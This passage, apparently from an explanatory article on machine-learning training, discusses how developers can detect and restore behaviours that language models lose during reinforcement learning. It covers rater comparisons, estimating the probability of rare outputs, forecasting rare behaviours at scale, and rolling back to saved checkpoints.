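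Answers from an earlier version of the same model take fewer resources to obtain. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes an algorithm in which raters compare an answer from the current policy with one from the version just before it. This helps if a behaviour vanishes suddenly, but in a gradual decline the previous version produces it almost as rarely as the current one. A frozen copy of the starting model, which Gauthier and colleagues used, avoids this problem, but its answers become weaker relative to the current policy's as training goes on.

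Showing raters a lost behaviour can prevent or correct an error in the reward model. To restore a behaviour that the policy no longer samples, developers also have to train the policy on examples of it, as Cook and colleagues did before reinforcement learning.

### Who gets the worse answers

Exploration in a released model exposes users to worse answers. In Hwang and Hwang's test, someone who asked once was less likely to get a correct answer from the varied model than from the collapsed one. Developers can partly avoid this by exploring only when they collect judgements. Asghari and colleagues drew varied answers for their simulated raters but always took the most likely token when they measured the model's performance.

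Raters can't always replace users, though. Judging a clarifying question properly may require a small trial with the people who made the ambiguous requests.

### Audits that don't wait for the behaviour

An auditor can look for a lost behaviour without waiting for the policy to produce it. The most direct way is to measure the probability the policy gives it, as Che and colleagues did with their single symbol for answering. Measuring the probability of any given sentence takes only one pass through the model. But the auditor needs a good collection of example questions, and the result covers only those questions.

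The model from before reinforcement learning can supply examples of lost behaviour. Comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts can also reveal losses that nobody thought to look for, which is how Yuan and colleagues found their 152 lost problems. The auditor has to draw many samples from both models, and the comparison can't show that a behaviour is missing if the earlier model lacked it too.

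When an output is too rare to measure by sampling, it is harder to estimate how often a model would produce it across all the inputs it might receive. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches on small models that always choose their most likely token. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the rare output and corrects for how much the search favoured them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates. Both gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

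*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. An auditor could then conclude that a behaviour had gone when it was only very rare. The paper's alternative splits the problem into easier steps and estimates the probability of each one separately. For example, if nine conditions each hold one time in ten given the previous ones, all nine hold one time in a billion. The method uses the model's internal activations instead of text, and relies on an approximate description of which activations are typical.

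The new method had the smaller error on models with one and four layers when over- and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted for more. Penalising underestimates more heavily makes sense for dangerous outputs, where a false alarm is the safer mistake. An auditor checking whether a good behaviour survives should penalise overestimates more heavily, since they would hide its loss. Both papers also estimate the probability of a single token, which is much simpler to define than a useful question.

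In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than its testers sent. They measured the probability that each test request would produce a certain behaviour, and found that the highest probability rises predictably with the number of requests. Suppose it is one in a million among 1,000 requests and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, a million requests will include one with a probability of about one in 1,000. These forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as in the test.

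Jones and colleagues forecast undesirable behaviours, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The same calculation could show whether any realistic request is still likely to produce a clarifying question, but they didn't test that use. All of these estimates can detect a lost behaviour but not restore it, and the auditor must specify the behaviour in advance.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

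Developers who save copies of a model during training can return to one that still shows the behaviour. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* while training a nine-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web. When entropy fell sharply while the agent's scores stopped improving, their program restored the policy and the optimiser's settings from before the collapse. Training then resumed with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced by a quarter.

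After the restart from step 20, entropy eventually recovered and the agent did better on validation questions than in the original run. This is only one run, and the researchers changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so it isn't clear which change helped. Each discarded step also wasted the time spent generating the agent's attempts, which averaged about 25 minutes per step.

Rollback can reverse a loss completely, but only if developers notice the loss and still have a good enough copy of the model. Che and colleagues' model nearly stopped answering within ten training steps, so a developer who saved a copy every 20 steps would have had to start again. A rollback trigger based on average entropy may also miss the loss of a single behaviour. Rollback doesn't correct the feedback either, so if the reward model undervalues clarifying questions, the resumed training will suppress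 them again unless developers first fix the scores or protect the behaviour.
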